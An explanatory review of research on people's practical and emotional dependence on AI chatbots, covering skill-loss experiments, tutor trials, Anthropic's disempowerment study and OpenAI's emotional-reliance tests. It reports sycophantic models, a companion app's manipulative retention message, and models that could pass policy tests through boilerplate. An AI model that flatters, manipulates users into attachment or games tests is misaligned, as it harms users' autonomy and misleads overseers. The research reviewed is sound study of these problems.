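Practical dependence includes losing the willingness to work alone as well as the ability. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested both in 1,222 American adults. Participants solved a series of problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

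People could skip any problem. A wrong answer cost them nothing, so the team treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

| Problems | Solved after AI was removed: AI group, others | Skipped: AI group, others |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% (no clear difference) |
| Reading comprehension | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

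The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers, so more of them stayed in the study. The second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6.

Giving up explains at most about half of the gap in each experiment, and wrong answers explain the rest. This estimate assumes that people in the AI group would have solved every extra problem they skipped.

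In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This matches the Turkish result, but people chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had AI, which suggests they were more able or motivated to begin with.

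These effects are hard to call dependence after 15 minutes. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, while many of the others had watched GPT-5 do them. Losing a useful tool without warning is also annoying, particularly when the pay doesn't depend on how many problems one solves. Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers could have a more lasting effect by changing people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and they turn to AI again. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up with daily use.

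### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults at work often learn by doing the job, and an assistant can let them finish the job without learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half the programmers could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

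The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The group with the assistant didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The scores differed most on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

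Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers at work. Four people left all the coding to the assistant. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, taking 22 minutes and scoring 65%. Two had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the scores are useful mainly for suggesting what a larger trial could test.

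In an early pilot, 35% of the people the researchers had told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. These were paid workers on a website, so they may just have been trying to save effort. Still, being unable or unwilling to program for an hour without an assistant is close to what critics mean by practical dependence.

Unlike the Turkish study, this experiment compared having an assistant with having none. It therefore shows that access to a chatbot can harm learning, but not whether a different chatbot would have done less harm.

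### AI tutors in university courses

Two large trials from 2026, each lasting a whole term, reached opposite results. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer students an assistant built on GPT-4o and the course materials. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

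The assistant probably didn't cause most of these large effects. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. If that 15% accounted for the whole fall in grades, their grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class.

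The trial also provides little evidence about hints. The assistant could guide students towards an answer, but it gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode switched on. This suggests that few people will turn on a safer mode if a company leaves it off by default.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Jun Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) instead encouraged instructors to design their own AI tools. They randomly assigned 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, to start either at once or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the student-level analysis and by 0.26 in the class-level analysis. Hamsa Bastani, a co-author, had earlier helped to show that AI can reduce learning.

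Most of these instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. That fits the Turkish study, but the tools also included simulations, role-play and exam practice, and the trial was too small to show which of them worked. One instructor changed the prompt several times to make the chatbot give hints instead of answers, but it kept answering the discussion questions.

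Other trials also suggest that AI help doesn't always weaken people. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains in preparation for the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) retested students after a delay. The most encouraging results came from combining AI with practice that required several correct answers in a row, though these gains were only marginally significant.

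### How practical dependence differs from emotional dependence

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendliness made people sadder to part from the chatbot, but it seems to matter little for practical dependence. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study used an ordinary coding helper, and presumably they wouldn't have learned more from a colder one. A warm tutor that asks for a first attempt should protect a student's skills better than a curt one that writes the essay. A company could therefore reduce either emotional or practical dependence without affecting the other.

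Constant availability may also matter less. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment in which some university students could use an AI tutor throughout a study session, while others had to study alone first. Those with continuous access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a later test. They tended to consult the tutor in small steps, whenever they got stuck. One session can't show what months of access would do, but the result suggests that making people wait for help isn't a reliable way to protect their skills.

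The two kinds of dependence also differ in how easily users notice them. Someone who misses a companion app knows it, but a student who has learned nothing may not find out until the exam. Still, the participants who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study reported learning less than the others did, so people have some awareness of the problem.

Practical dependence may also be easier to reverse. A student who skipped the practice can go back and do it, but someone grieving over a chatbot has no obvious equivalent. In most of these experiments, people failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. A test after half an hour can't show whether years of help would weaken an expert's skills.

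### When losing a skill is an acceptable trade

If an assistant does a job well and is available when needed, giving up the skill can free time for something better. Few people regret that they can't shoe a horse, and someone who asks for a translation of a letter from the tax office usually wants to read the letter rather than learn the language.

The trade is worse when people need the skill to check the assistant's work. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact code syntax to matter less as AI tools spread, and they left code writing out of their quiz because AI can easily correct syntax errors. They consider debugging, reading code and understanding concepts more important, because programmers need these skills to notice when the assistant is wrong. The AI group fell furthest behind in debugging, a skill that would have made the assistant safer to use.

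Giving up a skill is also a bad trade when other skills depend on it. Grace Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which any calculator can handle but children need to understand before they can learn algebra. An accountant who has forgotten how to divide fractions loses very little, but a ten-year-old who never learns may be unable to follow much of what school teaches next, and is too young to judge whether the convenience is worth it.

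Delegating work to an assistant can suit each person and still be bad for people collectively. If junior programmers delegate the work they would have learned from, companies may later run short of senior ones. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that societies have recovered from earlier technological changes by forming new skills, so any damage to that process would be especially serious. Fan doesn't claim that AI is already doing such damage across the population. Companies can see from their records what people do with an assistant, but not whether they could do it alone.

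## Records of real use and users' own accounts

Most trial participants are volunteers who use whichever chatbot the researchers give them. Companies' records cover people who chose their own assistant and used it as they pleased, including the few who used it most. These records show that some people feel unable to manage without an assistant, but they don't show whether a different assistant would have left them less dependent.

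### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them.

The team was looking for "disempowerment potential". They say an assistant disempowers someone if it leads them to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. It's seldom possible to tell from a transcript whether this happened, so the team looked for conversations in which it easily could. For example, a user might ask whether a partner is manipulative, and Claude might say yes after hearing only one side.

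Disempowerment and dependence can occur separately. Someone who sends a break-up message that Claude wrote, and regrets it, has been disempowered but may never use Claude again. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. In the researchers' example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. The researchers treat "reliance and dependency" as one of four amplifying factors, which are conditions that may make disempowerment more likely.

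A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. Reliance was moderate if the user had difficulty functioning without AI and felt distressed when it was unavailable, and severe if they couldn't function without it. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

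Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, gives these rates for severe cases.

| What Claude rated | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User's vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
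| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Moderate reliance was more common, at about one in every 450 to 500 conversations. Moderate or severe reliance appeared in roughly one in 400. At Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 40,000 showing severe reliance.

The team rated each conversation separately and didn't follow anyone from one to the next, so none of these figures is a share of users. Someone who consults Claude 50 times a week has 50 chances to appear in the count, so a few people could account for many of the cases. But a dependent person may mention their dependence in only one conversation out of hundreds, so the figures could also understate how common dependence is among users.

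In the severe cases, users asked Claude about medicine, law, parenting and work, and about decisions as small as "should I shower or eat first". Some worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's human support had collapsed, while in most the user had some support but with gaps. Users attached to Claude most often used it as a substitute therapist. They were usually attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had invented, which makes the personality Anthropic gives it more relevant to the question of design.

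Disempowerment potential was concentrated in personal subjects. Claude rated about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential, but under 1% of those about software. Anthropic stresses that users asked for this help, with requests such as "write this for me", and that Claude complied. An assistant could instead ask what the user wants from the relationship before drafting a message. The study doesn't compare such alternatives, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from Claude's design.

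### Rising rates and high approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the new models can't fully explain it. People also discussed personal subjects more often, but that doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it.

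Some of the increase could even have come from models making fewer mistakes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are troubling and 50 are complaints about basic errors. If the complaints fall by half, the troubling share rises from 5% to nearly 7%, even though the number of troubling conversations stays the same.

Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. Their approval rate fell below average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but those who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. A company that trained on these ratings would reward some answers that users later regret and others that mislead them without their noticing. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

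The team also tested whether selecting replies with a preference model would reduce disempowering answers. They used Claude to write 360 conversations designed to elicit such answers, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering answers among the selected replies barely changed as the batches grew.

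This preference model therefore put little pressure on an assistant in either direction. That is a better result than the thumbs-up ratings suggest, but an assistant that already tends to take over people's decisions would probably keep doing so after such training. The test was limited because its conversations were artificial and the model that judged the answers sometimes classified similar ones differently.

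### How concentrated emotional use is on ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues looked for emotional use among people who talk aloud to ChatGPT. They compared randomly chosen voice users with heavy users, defined as people who ranked in the top 1,000 for messages sent in Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day.

In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups answered a short survey. The groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority in either group saw it as a friend.

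The team then ran automated checks on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. For most of the emotional cues, most of these users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. So even most heavy users weren't using ChatGPT emotionally, and a company that tried to identify emotional use from time spent alone would pick out many of the wrong people.

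Over the three months of the study, emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined among heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, but they increased for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused these increases or whether something had happened in the users' lives.

Records of real use can be misleading, as a comparison of voice and text shows. In a separate set of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But when OpenAI and MIT assigned people to voice or text at random, the assistant's emotional cues were more common in text. Much of the difference on the platform may therefore come from who chooses voice and what they use it for, rather than from voice itself.

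### Selection and reverse causation

The same problem, called selection, affects comparisons between apps. Suppose 1,000 people use a warm companion app and another 1,000 use a plain assistant. Lonely people prefer the companion, so 600 of its users are lonely, compared with 100 of the assistant's. Suppose 10% of lonely people and 1% of everyone else become dependent on whichever chatbot they use.

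| | Lonely users who become dependent | Other users who become dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 60 of 600 | 4 of 400 | 64 |
| Plain assistant | 10 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 19 |

The companion app has more than three times as many dependent users, although its warmth has had no effect on anyone. Researchers could discover this by comparing lonely users only with other lonely users, but they can only match users on characteristics they have measured.

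Reverse causation is hard to rule out when a survey measures loneliness only after use has increased. If 20 users of a companion app get divorced, become lonely and triple the time they spend on it, a later survey will show that the heaviest users are unusually lonely. A reader might conclude that heavy use made them lonely, even though the loneliness came first.

Both problems affect the best-known survey of companion users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covered 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Overall, people who used it more intensively reported higher well-being. But those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves.

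The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Stanford University (2026) says it showed that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but the survey can't establish that cause because it measured use and well-being at the same time. Zhang and colleagues also found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, as one would expect if lonely people turn to chatbots for company.

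Users' stated reasons for using a chatbot are also an unreliable guide to how they use it. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51% described their relationship with its chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the conversations that 237 of the users shared, 80% of sessions involved seeking emotional or social support. A company that relied on users to say whether they wanted a companion would miss much of this use.

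Several teams have since followed people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots for company, which then seemed to make them lonelier. The study of Chinese adolescents, by contrast, had found no sign that dependence led to later anxiety or depression.

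A third project, led by Aalto University in Finland, covered two years. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that companions comforted people in the short term but could draw them away from human relationships. The underlying paper, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), relies partly on quasi-experiments, which compare groups found in existing social media data instead of assigning people to groups at random.

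These studies make it harder to attribute everything to loneliness that users already had. But they examine the effects of having a companion, and none compares a warm companion with a reserved one, or an app that is always open with one that closes, so even a proven effect on loneliness wouldn't show which part of the design caused it.

### When companies take a chatbot away

Companies sometimes remove a chatbot or change its character for everyone at once. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, because the timing doesn't depend on how any one user feels.

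An early example is Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes a case study in which users treated the change as the death of their companion. When another companion app, Soulmate, closed, some users mourned an irreversible death, while others tried to "reincarnate" their companion on a different service. Their response depended partly on whether they thought of the companion as tied to the app.

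Users can grieve the loss of a general assistant too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. On 6 and 7 August, it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of users protested, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

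Lai collected 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One person who used it as a creative partner called its loss a "huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users.

Many users also objected to how OpenAI made the change. They had paid for a choice of models and lost it without warning, and Lai argues that this turned private grievances into a collective protest. People often resist losing a choice even when they don't need it, so some of the anger may have had little to do with dependence.

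The protest continued into 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection of roughly 57,000 posts and found that 30% concerned either users' experiences with the model or their trust in OpenAI. Another 11% were about organising the campaign and 10% were about users' rights and AI governance, so by then the campaign was about much more than the loss of a companion.

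It is also unclear which feature of GPT-4o users missed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called its successors "cold" and "soulless", but disputes that the newer models had lost empathy. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over the loss of a model that felt "like a friend of my heart", and an English-speaking user who wanted the old model back because the new one reasoned badly.

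These episodes are good evidence that some people became attached to chatbots, including one that OpenAI sold as a general assistant. They also show distress at separation, but to establish dependence we would need to know whether the same people were still struggling a month later. Some may have adapted to GPT-5 within a week and stopped posting.

Users' grief at losing GPT-4o doesn't prove that it harmed them, since people also mourn a favourite café that was good for them. Nor does it prove that GPT-4o's personality made people more dependent than another would have. Millions of people had used it every day, and some might have mourned any assistant they had confided in for so long. To show that its design was responsible, researchers would need to take GPT-4o away from one group and a more reserved model away from a similar group that had used it for just as long, then compare how the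 two groups reacted.

OpenAI could have learned more than anyone else from the removal of GPT-4o in August. Paying users got it back and others didn't, so the company could have surveyed both groups for several weeks about their sleep, work and time with friends. People who pay are probably more attached to begin with, but OpenAI could have allowed for that by comparing paying and non-paying users whose earlier conversations were similar.

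### What young adults say about their own dependence

Users can describe experiences that don't appear in a company's records. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 said they felt dependent on chatbots.

The researchers asked everyone how 15 design aspects, such as speed, memory, price and human-like behaviour, affected their use. Only one clearly distinguished the dependent group from the rest: "How the AI chatbot validates or supports my thoughts and feelings". A typical dependent user said this somewhat increased their use, while a typical non-dependent user said it had no effect.

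That fits the experiments in which people preferred an assistant that took their side. But people aren't always good at explaining their own habits, and those who already depend on a chatbot may value its support more. The researchers also counted a difference only if it was large and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The dependent group gave higher ratings to several other aspects, including memory and human-like behaviour, though those differences missed the threshold. The result is a reason to test validation first, but it doesn't rule out the other 14 aspects.

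Most of the dependence these young adults described was practical. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Participants talked about turning to AI constantly, using it to save effort, and handing over their learning, decisions and emotional struggles. One programmer had moved from writing code to reviewing it and felt their skills fading. They also mentioned pressure to work faster, which no change to the chatbot would remove. Another participant knew they could learn without a chatbot but found it "much more intimidating" to tackle something new alone.

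Standard questionnaires largely failed to identify people who called themselves dependent. These people tended to disagree with statements about distress, loss of control and being unable to bear losing access. The questionnaires may measure a different problem, since most came from research on addiction or on dependence in relationships. Some participants may also have taken "dependent" to mean only that they used chatbots a lot.

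### Posts from people who say they are addicted

Role-play and romance are much more prominent among people who call themselves addicted. The University of British Columbia study, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), analysed 334 Reddit entries by people describing addictive use. Of the entries the team could classify, 125 mainly concerned escapist role-play, 86 concerned attachment to a companion and only 13 concerned endless questions.

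The team traces all three patterns to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. A role-player can rewrite a story until it is perfect, and a lonely person can create a partner who never disagrees. If this is right, customisation may contribute to dependence even though it seems to give users control.

Users blamed different features depending on how they used the chatbot. Role-players most often mentioned customisation (22 entries). People with companions mentioned agreeableness (13) and emotional manipulation by human-like chatbots (11). One user's example of manipulation was Character.AI's warning that people who delete their accounts will lose "the love that we shared".

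The entries also describe problems people had before they used the chatbot. Loneliness came up in 23 entries about companions, and maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life, came up in 22 about role-play. One person had long daydreamed this way but said Character.AI made it far more intense. The habit could make someone like that vulnerable, and the app could also make the habit worse.

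Users also described their attempts to stop. Simply cutting down or quitting helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Finding a substitute, such as writing stories or taking up a hobby, helped in 18 of 19. Spending more time with people helped all four companion users who reported trying it but none of the three role-players. These numbers are tiny, and people who succeed may be more likely to post about it, but the results suggest that making friends doesn't help users who weren't using the chatbot for friendship.

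### What is known about constant availability

Constant availability remains the least tested of the design choices suspected of making users dependent. Nearly all chatbots are available at all hours, so records of ordinary use rarely allow a comparison with limited availability.

In Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults, dependent users typically gave availability the highest possible rating for increasing their use, and the others gave it the second highest. Both groups rated it above validation. Availability didn't count as a difference between the groups because it seemed to attract nearly everyone. The survey suggests that availability increases use, but not that it explains who becomes dependent.

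Users who called themselves dependent typically opened a chatbot several times a day, and the others several times a week, but the typical session was equally long in both groups. This is consistent with dependence consisting of many quick checks, which constant availability makes possible. But the participants considered frequent use part of dependence, so frequent users may have called themselves dependent for that reason alone.

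Critics worry especially about use at night. Some participants turned to AI when nobody else was available, or to avoid bothering people. But the typical dependent user gave the lowest rating to a statement about losing sleep from excessive chatbot use. That is mildly reassuring about young adults who mostly use general assistants, but we learn little from it about people who talk to a companion chatbot in bed. The large studies of Claude and ChatGPT don't help much here, because Sharma and colleagues rated conversations one at a time and Phang and colleagues grouped them by day, without separating late-night use from the rest.

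Other accounts mention availability alongside other attractions. One Reddit user quoted by Shen and colleagues enjoyed having someone "there for me 24/7", but also being "complimented endlessly". An assistant that was always available but rarely gave praise might have appealed to this user much less. The worries about message limits in the Claude study show that interruptions upset some dependent users, but not whether limits prevent dependence or make people more anxious to return.

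The closest experiments, on Chai's delayed replies and on continuous access to an AI tutor, didn't measure emotional dependence or vary the hours when people could use the chatbot.

A company could directly test whether constant availability makes users dependent by closing its app overnight for a random half of a group of volunteers. After a few months, it could suspend the app for everyone for a weekend and compare how the two groups coped. It would have to give those without overnight access another source of help, since some might have nobody else to call.

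## Training and product changes that could reduce dependence

Companies could run a randomised trial like that on almost any feature of an assistant. They have mostly made changes and then published tests of the assistant's replies. Those tests can show that a model has stopped telling lonely people it is all they need, but not whether those people become less dependent.

The table shows how far anyone has tested each change for its effect on dependence or a related outcome, such as sadness at parting or exam results without AI.

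| Change | What it is meant to reduce | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings collected weeks later | Training that rewards first impressions | Nobody yet |
| Less weight on thumbs-up | Flattery | Models only |
| Emotional-reliance tests before release | Replies that encourage exclusive attachment | Models only |
| Less relationship-seeking personality | Sadness at parting | People, for four weeks |
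| Written rules on engagement | Replies that foster dependence | Models only |
| Goodbyes without a hook | Delays in leaving | People, for minutes |
| Break reminders | Very long sessions | In use, with no published effect on dependence |
| Session limits | Unlimited supply | Nobody yet |
| Hints before answers | Lost practice | People, with an exam afterwards |
| Pointing users to other people | Reliance on a single source of support | Models only |
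| Limits on memory | Flattery and the feeling of being known | People, for four weeks, with little effect |
| Reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Belief that it cares | Nobody yet |
| Pricing that doesn't reward time spent | The company's motive | Nobody yet |

### Later ratings and less weight on thumbs-up

An assistant trained on users' immediate approval learns to give responses that please them in the moment. Suppose someone asks for help with a break-up message and likes the draft. Two weeks later, the company could ask whether sending it was a good idea, or show the user the old conversation and ask for a new rating. It could then train the assistant on the later feedback.

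Anthropic's study of Claude conversations suggests that users would sometimes answer differently if asked later, because those who regretted acting on Claude's responses gave lower ratings. But users who had adopted false beliefs still approved, and waiting might not change their minds. A student who has stopped writing her own essays may also be delighted with ChatGPT after six weeks. To detect dependence, a company would have to ask a more specific question, such as whether she could have written her last essay herself.

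Delayed ratings are also slow to collect, and they come mostly from people who still use the product. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users come to regret relying on an assistant, and 200 of them leave. A survey of the remaining 800 would find that 12.5% had regrets, compared with 30% of the original 1,000.

Reducing the weight of thumbs-up ratings is easier. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company had changed how it uses feedback since the flattering GPT-4o update and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It doesn't describe those measures or say how much weight thumbs-up ratings now get.

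The weight can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of the mediocre poem, raters' approval favoured flattery by a reward gap of 0.32. Suppose a second signal, such as an expert's judgement of honesty, favours criticism by 0.10, and the company gives approval a weight of w:

combined gap = w × 0.32 − (1 − w) × 0.10

If the two signals count equally, the combined gap is 0.11. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that flatters half the time, training raises the rate of flattery to about 75%. Lowering w to 0.2 brings the rate down to about 46%.

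A company therefore needn't discard thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a thumbs-down is often the quickest sign that an answer was wrong. But giving these ratings less weight helps only if the other signals reward honesty, so it won't help if the experts also like being flattered.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

In the same August announcement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break and promised to change how ChatGPT handles important personal decisions. If someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons, without giving a verdict. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

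OpenAI made a larger change to ChatGPT's default model in October. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote guides to good and bad replies and trained the model to follow them. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

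OpenAI published three results for emotional reliance, which have different graders and different points of comparison.

| What OpenAI tested | Who judged the replies | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent real conversations | OpenAI's own estimate | GPT-5 as of August | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | Automated graders | GPT-5 as of August | 97% of replies acceptable, up from 50% |
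| 507 replies in difficult conversations | Psychiatrists and psychologists | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement, and their result is probably the most informative. They saw 42% fewer undesired replies from the October model than from GPT-4o, while the automated graders saw about 94% fewer than from the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had already said in August that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. If so, the improvement over GPT-4o should have been the larger of the two. The clinicians and the graders may have judged different conversations, but the clinicians may also have been stricter.

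The clinicians often disagreed with one another too. Across the mental health topics, two clinicians gave a reply the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. If each had approved half of the replies at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time. So the problem is difficult partly because professionals don't share a clear idea of what a good reply to an attached user looks like.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them" and that the user deserves connection with others. It also says it can be there anytime, and it ends by asking why talking to it feels easier than talking to people. A therapist might well ask that question, but it also invites another message. Asking whether the user has a friend they could call tonight would have been just as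 kind.

The same announcement estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. If the rate hasn't changed, 0.15% would be about 1.5 million people.

The estimate is uncertain because, when a detector looks for something rare, many of the people it flags can be false alarms, even if the detector is good. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are attached in this way, and the detector catches 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 700 people. The total would be 0.15%, as OpenAI reported, but nearly half of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

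These figures show that ChatGPT's replies changed. OpenAI didn't report whether attached users slept better, saw more of their friends or found it easier to go without ChatGPT. It could have found out by giving a random half of these users the new model a few weeks early. The tests also cover only emotional dependence, so a model could score 100% and still write all of a student's coursework.

### Tests that could block a release

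In October 2025 OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance in the standard safety tests for future models. By November, the system card for GPT-5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety, listed it as part of the review before release. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, the company added simulated conversations, according to the GPT-5.4 system card. In these, another program plays a difficult user and reacts to whatever the model writes, which gives the model more chances to fail than a single prepared question does.

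OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card (August 2026) gives, for several models, the percentage of replies that complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance. The test for under-18s uses a stricter policy.

| Model | Simulated conversations | Difficult cases involving under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% |
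| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.5% | 92.7% |

All these scores look high, partly because the simulated test scores each reply separately. If 1.1% of replies break the policy, as with the June model, about 20% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one bad reply. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.9%, the share rises to about 55%. Both figures assume that bad replies occur independently, but they probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, so ordinary conversations should contain far fewer bad replies.

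OpenAI considers the two models' results for emotional reliance comparable. But GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm, with 90.1% of its replies acceptable, compared with 96.7%. OpenAI released it anyway because an experiment with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. That decision may have been reasonable, but it shows that a bad score in the simulations doesn't automatically stop a launch, and the card gives no minimum score for emotional reliance.

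The next model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have done better than GPT-5.6 Sol both in simulated conversations about emotional reliance and in the test for under-18s, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to such tests. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an earlier card, he argues that they check only whether the model broke a policy, when what matters most is whether the reply helped or harmed the user. A model could pass by adding a sentence about the value of friends to every reply, and a company that also trains on the test will tend to get that sentence whether or not it helps users.

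MentalHealthBench partly addresses the complaint. OpenAI built it with more than 80 licensed experts and made it open to other developers. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, and measures whether replies are helpful as well as safe. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes it alongside the simulated conversations. However, the benchmark doesn't measure how people fare after reading the replies.

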